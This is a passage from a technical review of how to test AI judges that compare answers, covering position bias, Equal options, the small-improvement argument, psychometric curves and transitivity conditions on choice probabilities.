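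Only one setting exceeds the 50% ceiling, but the repeated calls provide a stricter test. If order had no effect, two calls in exchanged orders would disagree as often as two identical calls, because both rates would equal 2p(1 − p). With the article last, GPT-4o-mini's choices disagreed on 45.9% of order swaps but only 1.6% of identical calls, so almost none of its reversals were noise. GPT-OSS-120b's choices disagreed on 23.7% of order swaps, with nearly equal numbers for each slot, and on 14.9% of identical calls, so noise could account for more than half of its reversals.

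Similarity between the summaries did not explain the reversals. Reversed pairs averaged 0.876 on a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, and stable pairs averaged 0.868. In three of the eight settings, the reversed pairs were less similar than the stable ones. Zarei and colleagues suggest that the judges fell back on position throughout because length-matched summaries of the same article gave them little else to choose by.

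This is plausible but untested, since nobody rated the quality of the summaries. The judges may instead have detected real differences that the position bonus outweighed.

### Adding an Equal option

If position decides a verdict only when the judge sees no difference, letting the judge call the answers equal should reduce disagreement between the two orders. Zarei and colleagues repeated the comparisons with an Equal option. They counted a pair as a disagreement if the judge picked a different winner in each order (a reversal) or called the answers equal in only one order. Reversals became rarer in seven of the eight settings, but total disagreement rose in six. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but it called another 26.4% of pairs equal in one order and named a winner in the other, so its total disagreement rose to 39.2%.

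DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose the Equal option, but offering it changed the verdicts. With the article first, its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, and the share of verdicts for the first slot rose from 75.6% to 84.5%. An Equal option can therefore change how a judge chooses between A and B, as well as record its indifference.

How often the judge chose "Equal" also depended on its reasoning effort. On identical pairs, GPT-OSS-120b gave that answer 12.7% of the time at low effort, 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high, in a single run at each setting. Longer reasoning may have uncovered real differences or produced arguments for an arbitrary choice.

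An Equal verdict in both orders is better evidence than a reversed verdict that two answers are close. For the three judges that used the Equal option, pairs judged Equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs on which the judge named a winner in both orders. That gap is more than three times the gap between reversed and stable pairs.

Disagreement fell much further when Zarei and colleagues combined the option with a step they call reflection. The judge first wrote separate notes on each summary's consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency, without naming a winner. It then compared the summaries on each criterion, using the same notes for both orders.

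Combining the Equal option with reflection reduced total disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with judging each criterion with neither. For GPT-4o-mini with the article last, disagreement was 82.2% with neither, 61.1% with the Equal option alone, 63.2% with reflection alone and 36.4% with both. The combination did not always beat simply asking which summary was better. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with itself on 28.0% of comparisons when asked that question and 36.0% with the combination.

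Much of the agreement between orders came from judges answering "Equal". Under the combined method, they answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner both times, its choice changed when the order did in 42% to 51% of cases, about as often as random choices would, compared with 7% to 21% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b. The method therefore left those two judges with fewer but fairly stable verdicts, while GPT-4o-mini's remaining verdicts still depended heavily on position.

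### One criterion at a time

If reversals arose because a judge switched between criteria, asking about one criterion at a time should make them rarer. Zarei and colleagues found that it made them more common in seven of the eight settings when the judges had to pick a winner without writing notes first. For GPT-4o-mini with the article first, reversals rose from 28.0% to 73.8%.

This is weaker evidence against mixed criteria than it seems. Only three of the seven increases exceeded the noise band that Zarei and colleagues estimated by rewording the prompt and repeating calls. The judge also assessed all four criteria in a single call, so its verdict on one could have influenced the others.

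Forced choice can also create reversals. Two summaries may be equally fluent even though one is more informative, and a judge that must name the more fluent one has little basis for choosing except position. When judges wrote notes and could answer "Equal", the median disagreement was 4.0% on fluency and 10.3% on coherence, but 42.7% on informativeness. Informativeness may itself combine several criteria, because judging it requires deciding which facts matter most.

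The repeated calls are stronger evidence, at least against the explanation that the judge picks its criterion at random on each call. Such a judge would contradict itself as often on identical calls as on order swaps, but GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on only 1.6% of identical calls. The results for GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b are weaker evidence against random changes of criterion.

A judge might instead change its criterion when the order changes, for example by judging the second summary on the strengths of the first. Repeating calls in the same order would not reveal this. Asking about one criterion per call, in both orders, would be a better test.

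### Forced choices between acceptable answers

Forced choice hides information even when the judge has no position bias. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a rater considers more than one rating reasonable because the instructions are vague or context is missing. A response set records all of these ratings, but a forced choice records only one.

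In a comparison of A and B, a rater may accept only A, only B, or both. If f is the probability that a rater who accepts both picks A when forced to choose, then

share picking A = share accepting only A + f × (share accepting both).

Suppose 35% of raters accept only A, 35% accept only B, and the other 30% accept both and split evenly when forced to choose. Each answer then gets 50% of the forced choices. The result would be the same if half the raters accepted only A and half only B, or if everyone accepted both and chose by coin toss. A 50% split therefore doesn't show whether the raters are firmly divided or would accept either answer.

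Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if there is a separate option for every possible set. For a yes-or-no question, this could mean adding a "maybe" option and telling the judge to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. An ordinary Equal option may not identify these cases, because a judge might find both answers defensible but not equally good.

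The loss of information can change which judge looks best. In a test of eight AI judges of toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when measured against people's forced choices. When measured against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

However, each rater had given only one rating, so the researchers estimated the raters' response sets. In an analysis with five judges, they varied the assumed share of raters who had not chosen "toxic" but would have accepted it. Sonnet stayed ahead of Mistral Small when this share was 20% or less, but fell behind at 30%.

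A judge may also call a tie because of its instructions, even when people agree that one answer is better. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion. In each pair, one answer gave its full reasoning in plain text, and the other omitted or weakened a step but displayed citations. Two annotators both preferred the plain-text answer in 91 of 100 pairs.

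When Zhao and colleagues told judges more firmly to ignore citations, the judges stopped favouring the cited answer but called ties on some pairs where people saw a clear difference. They still distinguished correct conclusions from incorrect ones at least 93% of the time. When a separate call first removed the citations but kept the reasoning, the judges picked the better answer at least 96.5% of the time. The judges could detect the difference, so the ties had come from the instructions.

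### Ties from coarse scores

Some pipelines score each answer separately and then compare the scores, which can also produce ties between unequal answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the pairs tied, compared with 16.1% under the reference scores supplied with the data.

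Landesberg then had the same model compare 7,000 pairs directly, and ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. On 3,662 of these pairs, the judge's separate scores had tied although the reference scores differed. Direct comparison was right on 78.5% of them, and its accuracy rose from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones. GPT-5 could therefore detect a difference in most of these tied pairs when it compared them directly.

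*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges, including three trained specifically for judging, and found that their scores clustered near the top of the scale, with many ties. But direct comparison is not always more accurate than scoring. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant overall difference in agreement with people between judges scoring replies and judges comparing them. Many judges gave every reply the same score, but Qwen 2.5 72B varied its scores, and on coherence it agreed with people more when it scored replies (0.353) than when it compared them (0.245), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

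Switching from separate scoring to direct comparison can also reverse a verdict. Wang and colleagues found that judges sometimes preferred the answer they had scored lower. Presentation affects separate scoring too. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order within scoring rubrics changed GPT-OSS-120B's top-ranked answer 21% to 38% of the time, even though it was the judge with the least average bias.

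Human judges' ties are better evidence of closeness, at least between whole models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers. The rate was 21.1% for pairs that won about equally often.

Human scores can also be too coarse, so Brocai and Becker repeated their essay analysis without the pairs that had equal marks. All six judges were still more consistent when the marks differed by at least two points than when they differed by one.

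### Expected results for the invented judges

The five invented judges show which explanations these tests can separate. The table assumes that a judge chooses "Equal" whenever it considers the answers and sees no difference between them, and that the two answers the indifferent judge compares are equally accurate.

| Judge | Identical calls that disagree | Reversals | With an Equal option | Told to consider only accuracy |
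|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 50%, half for each slot | Always "Equal" | Still guesses |
| First-slot | 0% | 100%, all for the first slot | Still picks the first answer | Still picks the first answer |
| Incapable | 50% | 50%, half for each slot | Always "Equal" | Still guesses |
| Two-criteria | 50% | 50%, half for each slot | Always names a winner | Always picks A |
| Cyclic | 0% | 0% | Always picks A | Always picks B |

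Swapping the order again singles out the first-slot judge, and telling the judges to consider only accuracy singles out the two-criteria judge. The Equal option should also separate the two-criteria judge from the indifferent and incapable ones, but DeepSeek-V3.1's behaviour shows that real judges may not use the option as assumed in the table.

The cyclic judge passes the order-swap test. Its switch to B under the accuracy instruction shows only that accuracy did not decide its original verdict. The indifferent judge gives the same results as the incapable judge on every test, because neither detects a difference between A and B, however the prompt presents them.

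## Tests that change the answers themselves

Changing the answers can distinguish an indifferent judge from an incapable one. If a developer slightly improves one answer and reruns the comparison, a judge that had rated the two answers equal should now prefer the improved one, while a judge that can't detect that kind of difference should keep choosing at random.

### The small-improvement argument

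*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells a puzzle that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. A child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner then brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a few small advantages such as a bell. The child prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't choose between it and the pony. If the first bicycle and the pony had been equally attractive, the better bicycle would also have been better than the pony, so the two were not equal, although neither was better.

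Ronald de Sousa discussed this reasoning in 1974, and Joseph Raz later applied it to careers in law and music, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Neither career seems better, yet a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Ruth Chang, who named this the small-improvement argument, thinks such options may still be comparable because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

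John Broome replies that the hesitation may come from vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. If the two careers are such a case, it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, and a small improvement can leave the pair on the borderline. *The small improvement argument* (2008) likewise objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

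Broome also argues that vagueness and incomparability can't coexist. He considers a series of tiny improvements to A that ends with A clearly better than B. If A and B were incomparable for part of the series, where that part ends would presumably be vague. At some step it would be false that B is better, but indeterminate whether A is better. Under Broome's "collapsing principle", A is then better, which contradicts the indeterminacy. Since betterness plainly has borderline cases, Broome rejects incomparability. The principle is controversial, and several philosophers have published counterexamples to it.

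A developer can use the argument without settling this dispute. Incomparability, parity and vagueness all allow A+, the improved version of A, to beat A without beating B, but if A and B were exactly equal, A+ would have to beat both.

### Turning the argument into a test

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that a person's choices can reveal indecision, although economists have commonly held that choices can reveal only preference or indifference. On their criterion, a person is indifferent between two options only if both compare in the same way with every third option. A person who prefers the bicycle with a bell to the plain bicycle, but not to the pony, is therefore not indifferent between the plain bicycle and the pony.

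*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) extends the criterion to choices that vary between occasions. In one of its examples, a person picks x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always picks y over z. These probabilities describe the child's predicament if x is the pony, y the better bicycle and z the plain one.

The criterion needs adjusting for AI judges. It counts y as preferred to z only if the person always picks y. A language model at any temperature above zero gives every token some probability, so every such judge would count as indifferent between all answers. Ok and Tserenjigmid note that someone who picks one option 99% of the time probably prefers it, so they treat the criterion as a necessary condition for indifference and not as proof of it. A developer testing a judge would have to choose a cut-off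 for preference, such as picking the same answer in 90% of calls.

The test starts with two answers, A and B, that each win about half of the judge's verdicts across both presentation orders. The developer writes A+, a copy of A with one clear improvement, and has the judge compare it with A and with B. If the judge was indifferent between A and B, A+ should beat both. If the judge can't detect this kind of improvement, A+ should beat neither. If the judge treats A and B as incomparable, A+ should beat A but not B.

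### Distance between answers

The third pattern is impossible under the Bradley–Terry model. If A and B split evenly, they have the same score, so A+ must beat them both at the same rate. He and Natenzon study a more flexible formula called moderate utility:

P(a beats b) = F( (u(a) − u(b)) / d(a, b) ).

Here u(a) is the value of answer a, and d(a, b) is a distance that grows as the answers become more different in kind. F turns the result into a probability and can be the logistic function. For the same difference in value, a larger distance brings the choice closer to a coin toss.

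Suppose A and B have equal value and A+ is worth 0.5 more. A+ is almost the same text as A, so the distance between them might be 0.2, and A+ then beats A with probability logistic(0.5 / 0.2), or 92%. B might be a completely different kind of answer, at a distance of 5 from A+, and A+ then beats B with probability logistic(0.5 / 5), or 52%.

He and Natenzon prove that choice probabilities fit this formula exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. This condition means that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C more often than the lower of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C more than 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 80%, and weak stochastic transitivity at least 50%.

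People produce this pattern even when there is a right answer. In an experiment by Tversky and Russo, prisoners in Michigan tried to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. They picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% against the one with a different shape. If F is logistic, the differently shaped pair was about 2.4 times as distant as the similarly shaped pair.

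Any two rectangles can be compared in area. The prisoners found some pairs harder to judge than others, which is a mild form of incapacity. So if A+ beats A more easily than it beats B, the judge isn't indifferent in the way Bradley–Terry assumes, but A and B may still be comparable.

He and Natenzon also describe an experiment with gambles that is close to the small-improvement test. Researchers adjusted a risky and a safe gamble for each of 21 students until the student was about equally likely to pick either. Students then chose a gamble that was better than the safe one in every respect 95% of the time when the alternative was the safe gamble, and 78% of the time when it was the risky one. They could still see the improvement when the gambles differed in kind, but less reliably.

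A larger improvement helps to distinguish a hard comparison from a lasting conflict. In the formula, at a distance of 5, A+ would beat B 52% of the time with an improvement of 0.5 and 90% of the time with an improvement of 11. But a judge that picks a criterion at random and uses brevity in half its calls will keep choosing a shorter B in those calls, however accurate A+ becomes. The two cases are hard to tell apart with a small improvement, because estimating a win rate to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 1,500 independent calls.

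### Improving both answers

The test can also make a small quality gap look like incomparability. Suppose a judge scores answers on a single scale and notices only differences of more than one point. A scores 6 and B scores 6.6, so the judge can't tell them apart. The developer then improves A by 1.2 points to make A+, which scores 7.2. The judge now prefers A+ to A but sees no difference between A+ and B, so A and B appear incomparable even though B is slightly better.

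Improving B by the same amount exposes the mistake. B+ is worth 7.8, so it beats A by 1.8 points, whereas incomparability predicts that B+ won't beat A either. This works for any single scale, because

(A+ − B) + (B+ − A) = 2 × improvement.

At least one of the two gaps on the left must be as large as the improvement. A judge that detects the improvement when comparing A+ with A should therefore detect at least one of those gaps. If it detects neither, a single scale with a fixed threshold can't explain its verdicts.

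### Results for the invented judges

For the five invented judges, let A+ be slightly more accurate and slightly shorter than A. A+ has to be better on both criteria because the two-criteria judge would otherwise sometimes compare it with A on a criterion where they are equal. The table gives the expected win rates over both orders.

| Judge | A over B | A+ over A | A+ over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 100% | 100% |
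| First-slot | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Incapable | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two-criteria | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Cyclic | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Improving an answer separates the indifferent judge from the incapable one. The incapable judge gives the same result as the first-slot judge on this test, but swapping the order of the answers tells them apart. The test can't diagnose the cyclic judge, because that judge's verdicts on A and B were already stable.

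The result for the incapable judge depends on which improvement the developer makes. Suppose A is a correct proof and B contains a false step that the judge misses. If the developer corrects a spelling mistake in A, the judge may well notice, and would then prefer A+ to both A and B, as an indifferent judge would. In a sense the judge is indifferent, since it mistakenly considers A and B equally good. To detect incapacity, the developer must improve the quality that the judge may be unable to assess, such as the validity of a step.

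### Missing evidence from AI judges

No published study appears to have run the full small-improvement test on an AI judge. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) reviews research on decisions by language models and finds no study showing that a model can identify incomparable options. Economic studies of these models assume that a model either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them, so they don't test for incomparability.

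Wang also doubts that choices alone can distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty. This seems too pessimistic about equality, because choosing A+ over A but not over B would be evidence that A and B are not equal. The doubt is more justified for uncertainty, as the rectangles show.

Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments provide some evidence on the first half of the test. Language models almost always rejected an investment that offered a lower return for the same risk. But the prompt stated the returns and risks as numbers, and recognising a better argument in an essay is much harder.

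Wang sketches a system that would pass the test. It contains several reward models that weigh the same objectives slightly differently, and it reports a preference only if they all agree. In the photosynthesis example, the thorough explanation scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for liveliness, and the vivid one scores 4 and 8. One reward model gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and liveliness 0.4, and another reverses the weights. The first scores the thorough explanation higher, by 6.4 to 5.6, and the second scores the vivid one higher by the same margin, so the system reports no preference.

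Raising the vivid explanation's accuracy by half a point makes it score higher than its earlier version under both reward models. But the first model still scores the thorough explanation higher, by 6.4 to 5.9, so the models still rank the two explanations differently. The system would treat the explanations as incomparable until an improvement was large enough to make one score higher under both models. Wang offers this only as a concept and doesn't test it.

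A judge that picked one of these reward models at random for each call would be a mixture of rankings. It would always prefer the improved vivid explanation to the original, but would still split evenly between the vivid and thorough ones. A positive result in the small-improvement test therefore wouldn't show whether the judge weighed both criteria and couldn't decide, or used one criterion per call and never faced a conflict between them.

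### Choice probability against a known quality gap

Testing one improvement gives only one point of comparison, so a developer learns more by preparing pairs with several known quality gaps and plotting the judge's choice probability against the gap. Psychologists call the result a psychometric curve. It is usually S-shaped, because people find nearby values hard to distinguish and distant ones easy.

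The earlier formula for position bias gives a simple version, with k × gap as the part due to the answers. When A comes first,

P(judge picks A) = logistic(k × gap + b),

where the gap is A's quality minus B's. The slope k measures how well the judge discriminates. The position bonus b moves the curve sideways and, as before, changes sign when A comes second.

Suppose A is one point better than B, and two judges have the same position bias, b = 1. A judge with a slope of 2 picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 73% when it comes second. A judge with a slope of 0.2 picks A 77% of the time when A comes first and 31% when it comes second. The second judge usually changes its choice when the order changes, although its bias in log-odds is the same. A gap of b / k cancels the bias, which is half a point for the first judge and five points for the second.

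*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a second constant for a judge's bias toward a particular model's answers. This constant shifts the curve the same way whichever answer comes first.

The curve distinguishes the three explanations more reliably than a single improvement can. If a judge has a steep curve but picks each answer in a pair equally often, it probably finds those two answers nearly equal. A flat curve suggests that the judge can't detect differences in quality. If the curve is steep when the judge compares successive versions of A with each other but flat when it compares them with B, the judge finds A and B hard to compare.

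A flat curve may reflect low effort rather than a permanent lack of ability. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) derives the S-shape for a decision maker who chooses how finely to distinguish between options when information is costly. A judge might likewise have a steeper curve if it spent more effort on each comparison, so the slope describes a judge under one prompt and one effort setting.

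Reasoning can also make a judge look less biased than it is. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) fits similar curves to models' moral verdicts. When a Claude Haiku model reasoned first, one measure of its bias fell by 59%, but its bias relative to the scale of the curve hardly changed (from −1.11 to −1.21), because the model had become more decisive rather than more neutral. According to the paper, an estimate near zero also doesn't prove there is no bias, since the margin of error may include a bias large enough to matter.

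Choi and colleagues propose a rougher measure of discrimination, which divides the range of quality a judge finds in a set of items by the range people find. A ratio well below 1 means the judge rates the items as more alike than people do. Like their reliability measure, this ratio can look good for a judge that merely rewards length, but a curve plotted against known gaps would reveal the mistake.

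### A ladder of improvements

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) come closest to producing such a curve for AI judges in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They wrote ten tasks with five requirements each and built a series of answers in which each met one more requirement than the last, making it better by construction. They also made 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. Three small judges compared all the pairs in both orders and could declare a tie.

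| Judge | Better answer wins, one step apart | Equal pairs: same answer wins twice | Equal pairs: same slot wins twice | Equal pairs: tie in one order only | Equal pairs: tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

All three judges always picked the better answer when it was five steps ahead. When it was one step ahead, Llama picked it 61% of the time, which is what we would expect if quality decided about 22% of the pairs and position decided the rest. Llama's preference for one slot usually outweighed a difference of one requirement.

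Qwen2.5-14B detected every one-step improvement, but it also picked the same answer in both orders on 27 of the 60 equal pairs, so it must have responded to something other than the requirements, such as style. Qwen2.5-32B came closest to the indifferent judge. It detected nearly all the improvements and chose a tie in both orders on more than half of the equal pairs.

Usami and colleagues didn't compare an improved answer with the equally good, differently worded version of the original, so this was not a full small-improvement test. Adding that comparison would complete the test with little extra work. Ten artificial tasks would still be too few to establish how these judges behave on other tasks.

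A stricter prompt stopped Qwen2.5-32B from naming any winners among the equal pairs. It also cut the judge's success at one step from 94% to 50%, because the judge called the missed improvements ties. The prompt may have made the judge require a larger gap before naming a winner without changing its ability to tell answers apart, or it may have weakened that ability. Usami and colleagues point out that results from two prompts can't distinguish between these possibilities.

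They found the same trade-off on 102 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with labelled answers. The strict prompt cut Qwen2.5-32B's wrong verdicts from 35 to 16 out of 204, but it also cut correct verdicts from 168 to 120. The size of this second drop depends on the judge. Two others lost far fewer correct verdicts on the same items, with gpt-oss-120b falling only from 182 to 177.

### Comparing an answer with itself

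If the two answers shown to the judge are identical, the quality gap is exactly zero and the correct verdict is a tie. In 4,000 such comparisons in *The Format is the Filter*, Qwen returned a tie 99.6% of the time and DeepSeek 95.8%, but Nemotron, which strongly favors the first slot, did so only 42.3% of the time.

The control catches a severe position bias but can miss a milder one, such as Qwen's and DeepSeek's slight lean towards the second slot when the answers differed. In a starker example from Usami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical non-blank texts, yet picked the same slot in both orders on 58 of the 60 pairs of differently worded answers of equal quality.

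Usami and colleagues call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in darkness. They found that the measured error rate depends on which identical texts a developer uses. Llama named a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers. Pooling those pairs with the ordinary texts would give an error rate of 67%, even though Llama made no errors on the ordinary texts.

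A judge can also pass the control and still judge badly. Under a strict prompt, one version of Qwen3.5-35B declared a tie on all 485 pairs of identical answers, but it picked the labelled answer in only 58 of 154 calls on questions about following precise instructions.

Computer programs make a more demanding control, because two programs can look different and still do exactly the same thing. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 sets of three short programs: a correct one, a different one with identical outputs, and a faulty one. They confirmed the outputs by checking every permitted input. Three judges declared a tie between the two correct programs every time, in both orders. Two of them also picked the first correct program over the faulty one in more than 95% of calls. This is strong evidence that judges can recognise equal answers that are not identical, at least on simple problems with a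 definite standard. The judges did not compare the second correct program with the faulty one, so the test does not show whether they would rank both correct programs alike against a worse one.

### Disagreement and ignorance in a dice experiment

An even split can also mean that qualified people disagree. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tried to separate real disagreement from a judge's ignorance. The test used 500 three-sided dice with known biases. Each die stood for a group of experts and each roll for one expert's label, so a fair die represented an evenly divided group. GPT-5.6-terra read a description of each die, which could be uninformative or almost complete, and predicted how 100 rolls would come out.

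A judge that knows a die is fair and a judge that knows nothing about it may both predict an even split. To separate them, Lail combined the prediction with up to ten actual rolls in a statistical model that divides uncertainty into two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement + expected information from one more label.

The second part measures ignorance, because another label adds little information once the die's probabilities are known. As the model received more rolls, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true average of 0.892. Across the dice, estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with prediction error but only 0.08 with real disagreement.

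The judge's confidence was useless for this purpose. GPT-5.6-terra reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100 when the description was uninformative and 0.4 when it gave a weak hint, but its errors were almost the same size in both cases.

To separate ignorance from disagreement, the statistical model used both the judge's predictions and a label for how informative each description was, which developers rarely have for ordinary prompts. On 3,113 language questions that 100 people had each answered, Lail's method for choosing which items to send to experts removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for a method based on total uncertainty. But simply choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3. The dice results show that ignorance and disagreement can be separated in principle, but the results on language questions don't yet establish that a developer can measure a judge's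 ignorance on real material.

### Undetermined preferences

The small-improvement test relies on a judge splitting its verdicts when it has no basis for choosing, but the judge may instead apply an arbitrary rule every time. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models someone's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. In some cases the ranking didn't determine the answer. For example, if someone ranks four items in the order w, x, y, z, the ranking doesn't show whether they prefer w and z together to x and y together.

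All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20. They usually did not say that this was an assumption. A judge that chose this way would have a flip rate near zero on pairs with no right order. The small-improvement test would not detect the problem, because the verdicts on A and B would never be evenly split.

When given only some of a person's preferences between pairs of items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often named a preference that the information didn't support. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight OSS-120B often called items incomparable even though a chain of stated preferences connected them. Offering the reply "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini recognise undetermined cases, but it led Claude to choose that reply even when the stated preferences determined the answer.

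These questions concerned another person's preferences, and a judge may behave differently when it assesses answers itself. Even so, a developer can't assume that a judge will identify incomparable answers, or that it is right when it labels answers incomparable. A better test would include both pairs that the stated criteria settle and pairs that they leave open, and count the judge's errors on each kind separately.

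## Tests that compare three or more answers

A single noisy ranking can produce cycles, so observing a cycle is weak evidence of intransitive preference. Researchers need to know how many cycles noise alone would produce and which choice probabilities no noisy ranking could produce.

### Cycles from noise alone

A judge that is indifferent among three answers and compares each pair once produces a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight equally likely patterns of verdicts are cycles and the other six are rankings. Biologists use the same benchmark. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* counted females' choices among three males as transitive only if they matched a ranking significantly more often than six times in eight.

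Making more calls per pair doesn't lower this rate. The majority of three fair coin tosses is heads half the time, like a single toss, so an indifferent judge's majority verdicts still form a cycle a quarter of the time. The benchmark therefore applies to *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which makes three calls per pair and then counts cycles among the summaries of each document.

Noise produces fewer cycles when the answers differ in quality. If A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores one point apart, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% and A beats C 88%. If the judge compares each pair once, the verdicts form a cycle 12.7% of the time. With scores three points apart, the rate is 0.4%.

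These figures help interpret published cycle rates. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The study left out triples in which one answer won the first two comparisons, since no third verdict could then complete a cycle. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a third of the remaining triples, so all three judges produced fewer cycles than guessing would. But a single noisy ranking with scores roughly a point apart would produce about as many cycles as even the highest of these rates.

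Zarei and colleagues counted cycles only among triples of summaries for which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders on all three pairs. They found cycles in at most 1.7% of these triples, and none in four of their eight settings. A judge guessing at random would still have produced cycles in a quarter of them, so the remaining verdicts were not guesses. But the filter itself removes many cycles. Requiring the same verdict twice doubles each gap in log-odds, which would cut the rate in the example above from 12.7% to 2.8%.

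A count of cycles is also a poor measure of how far a judge is from having a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with 102 options, in which a chooser follows one ranking on every pair but one. Reversing a pair two places apart creates one cycle, but reversing the top and bottom options creates 100, because every option in between completes a cycle. Any score based on the number of cycles, such as the ζ that Pokharel and colleagues used, has this weakness.

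### Three conditions on choice probabilities

Conditions on the choice probabilities themselves avoid this problem. P(AB) is the probability that the judge picks A over B, so P(BA) = 1 − P(AB). Each condition must hold whichever answers take the places of A, B and C.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If P(AB) ≥ 1/2 and P(BC) ≥ 1/2, then P(AC) ≥ 1/2 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | If P(AB) ≥ 1/2 and P(BC) ≥ 1/2, then P(AC) is at least the larger of the two |
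| Mixture condition | P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1 |

The mixture condition is equivalent to the 200% limit on the sum of the three rates around a cycle, since P(CA) = 1 − P(AC). With up to five answers, a mixture of rankings can produce the choice probabilities if and only if every triple meets this condition. With six or more, the probabilities must also satisfy other inequalities.

Strong transitivity implies weak transitivity. With three answers it also implies the mixture condition, because subtracting P(AC) from the sum of P(AB) and P(BC) leaves at most the smaller of those two. But neither weak transitivity nor the mixture condition implies the other. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* with the two middle examples below.

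| P(AB), P(BC), P(AC) | P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 80%, 85% | 55% | holds | holds | holds |
| 100%, 100%, 50% | 150% | holds | fails | fails |
| 60%, 60%, 40% | 80% | fails | fails | holds |
| 90%, 90%, 40% | 140% | fails | fails | fails |

A judge that always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time, has a clear majority order, with a tie between A and C. But it can't be drawing from a set of rankings, because any ranking that puts A over B and B over C must also put A over C. The judge with probabilities of 60%, 60% and 40% for the same pairs has a cycle in its majority verdicts, although each verdict could come from a consistent ranking, as in Condorcet's example.

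### What "random utility" implies

Researchers call many of these models "random utility" models, but they mean different things by the term. In all of them, chance affects the scores, and the chooser picks the option with the highest score at that moment. The models' implications depend on how chance affects the scores.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses the term for a fixed score plus independent noise with the same distribution for every item. The probability of choosing one item over another then depends only on the gap between their scores and rises with it. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C, so strong transitivity must hold.

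*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) also starts from fixed scores but lets the noise differ from pair to pair. If the noise is symmetric, the answer with the higher score still wins at least half the time, so weak transitivity holds. Strong transitivity and the mixture condition can both fail, because a judge might be almost certain about A against B and B against C but hesitate over A against C. If the noise is asymmetric, even weak transitivity can fail, although the scores have a clear order.

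Wasson and colleagues test what they call the general random utility model, in which the scores can vary together in any way as long as no two ever tie. This model is a mixture of rankings and implies the mixture condition but not weak transitivity.

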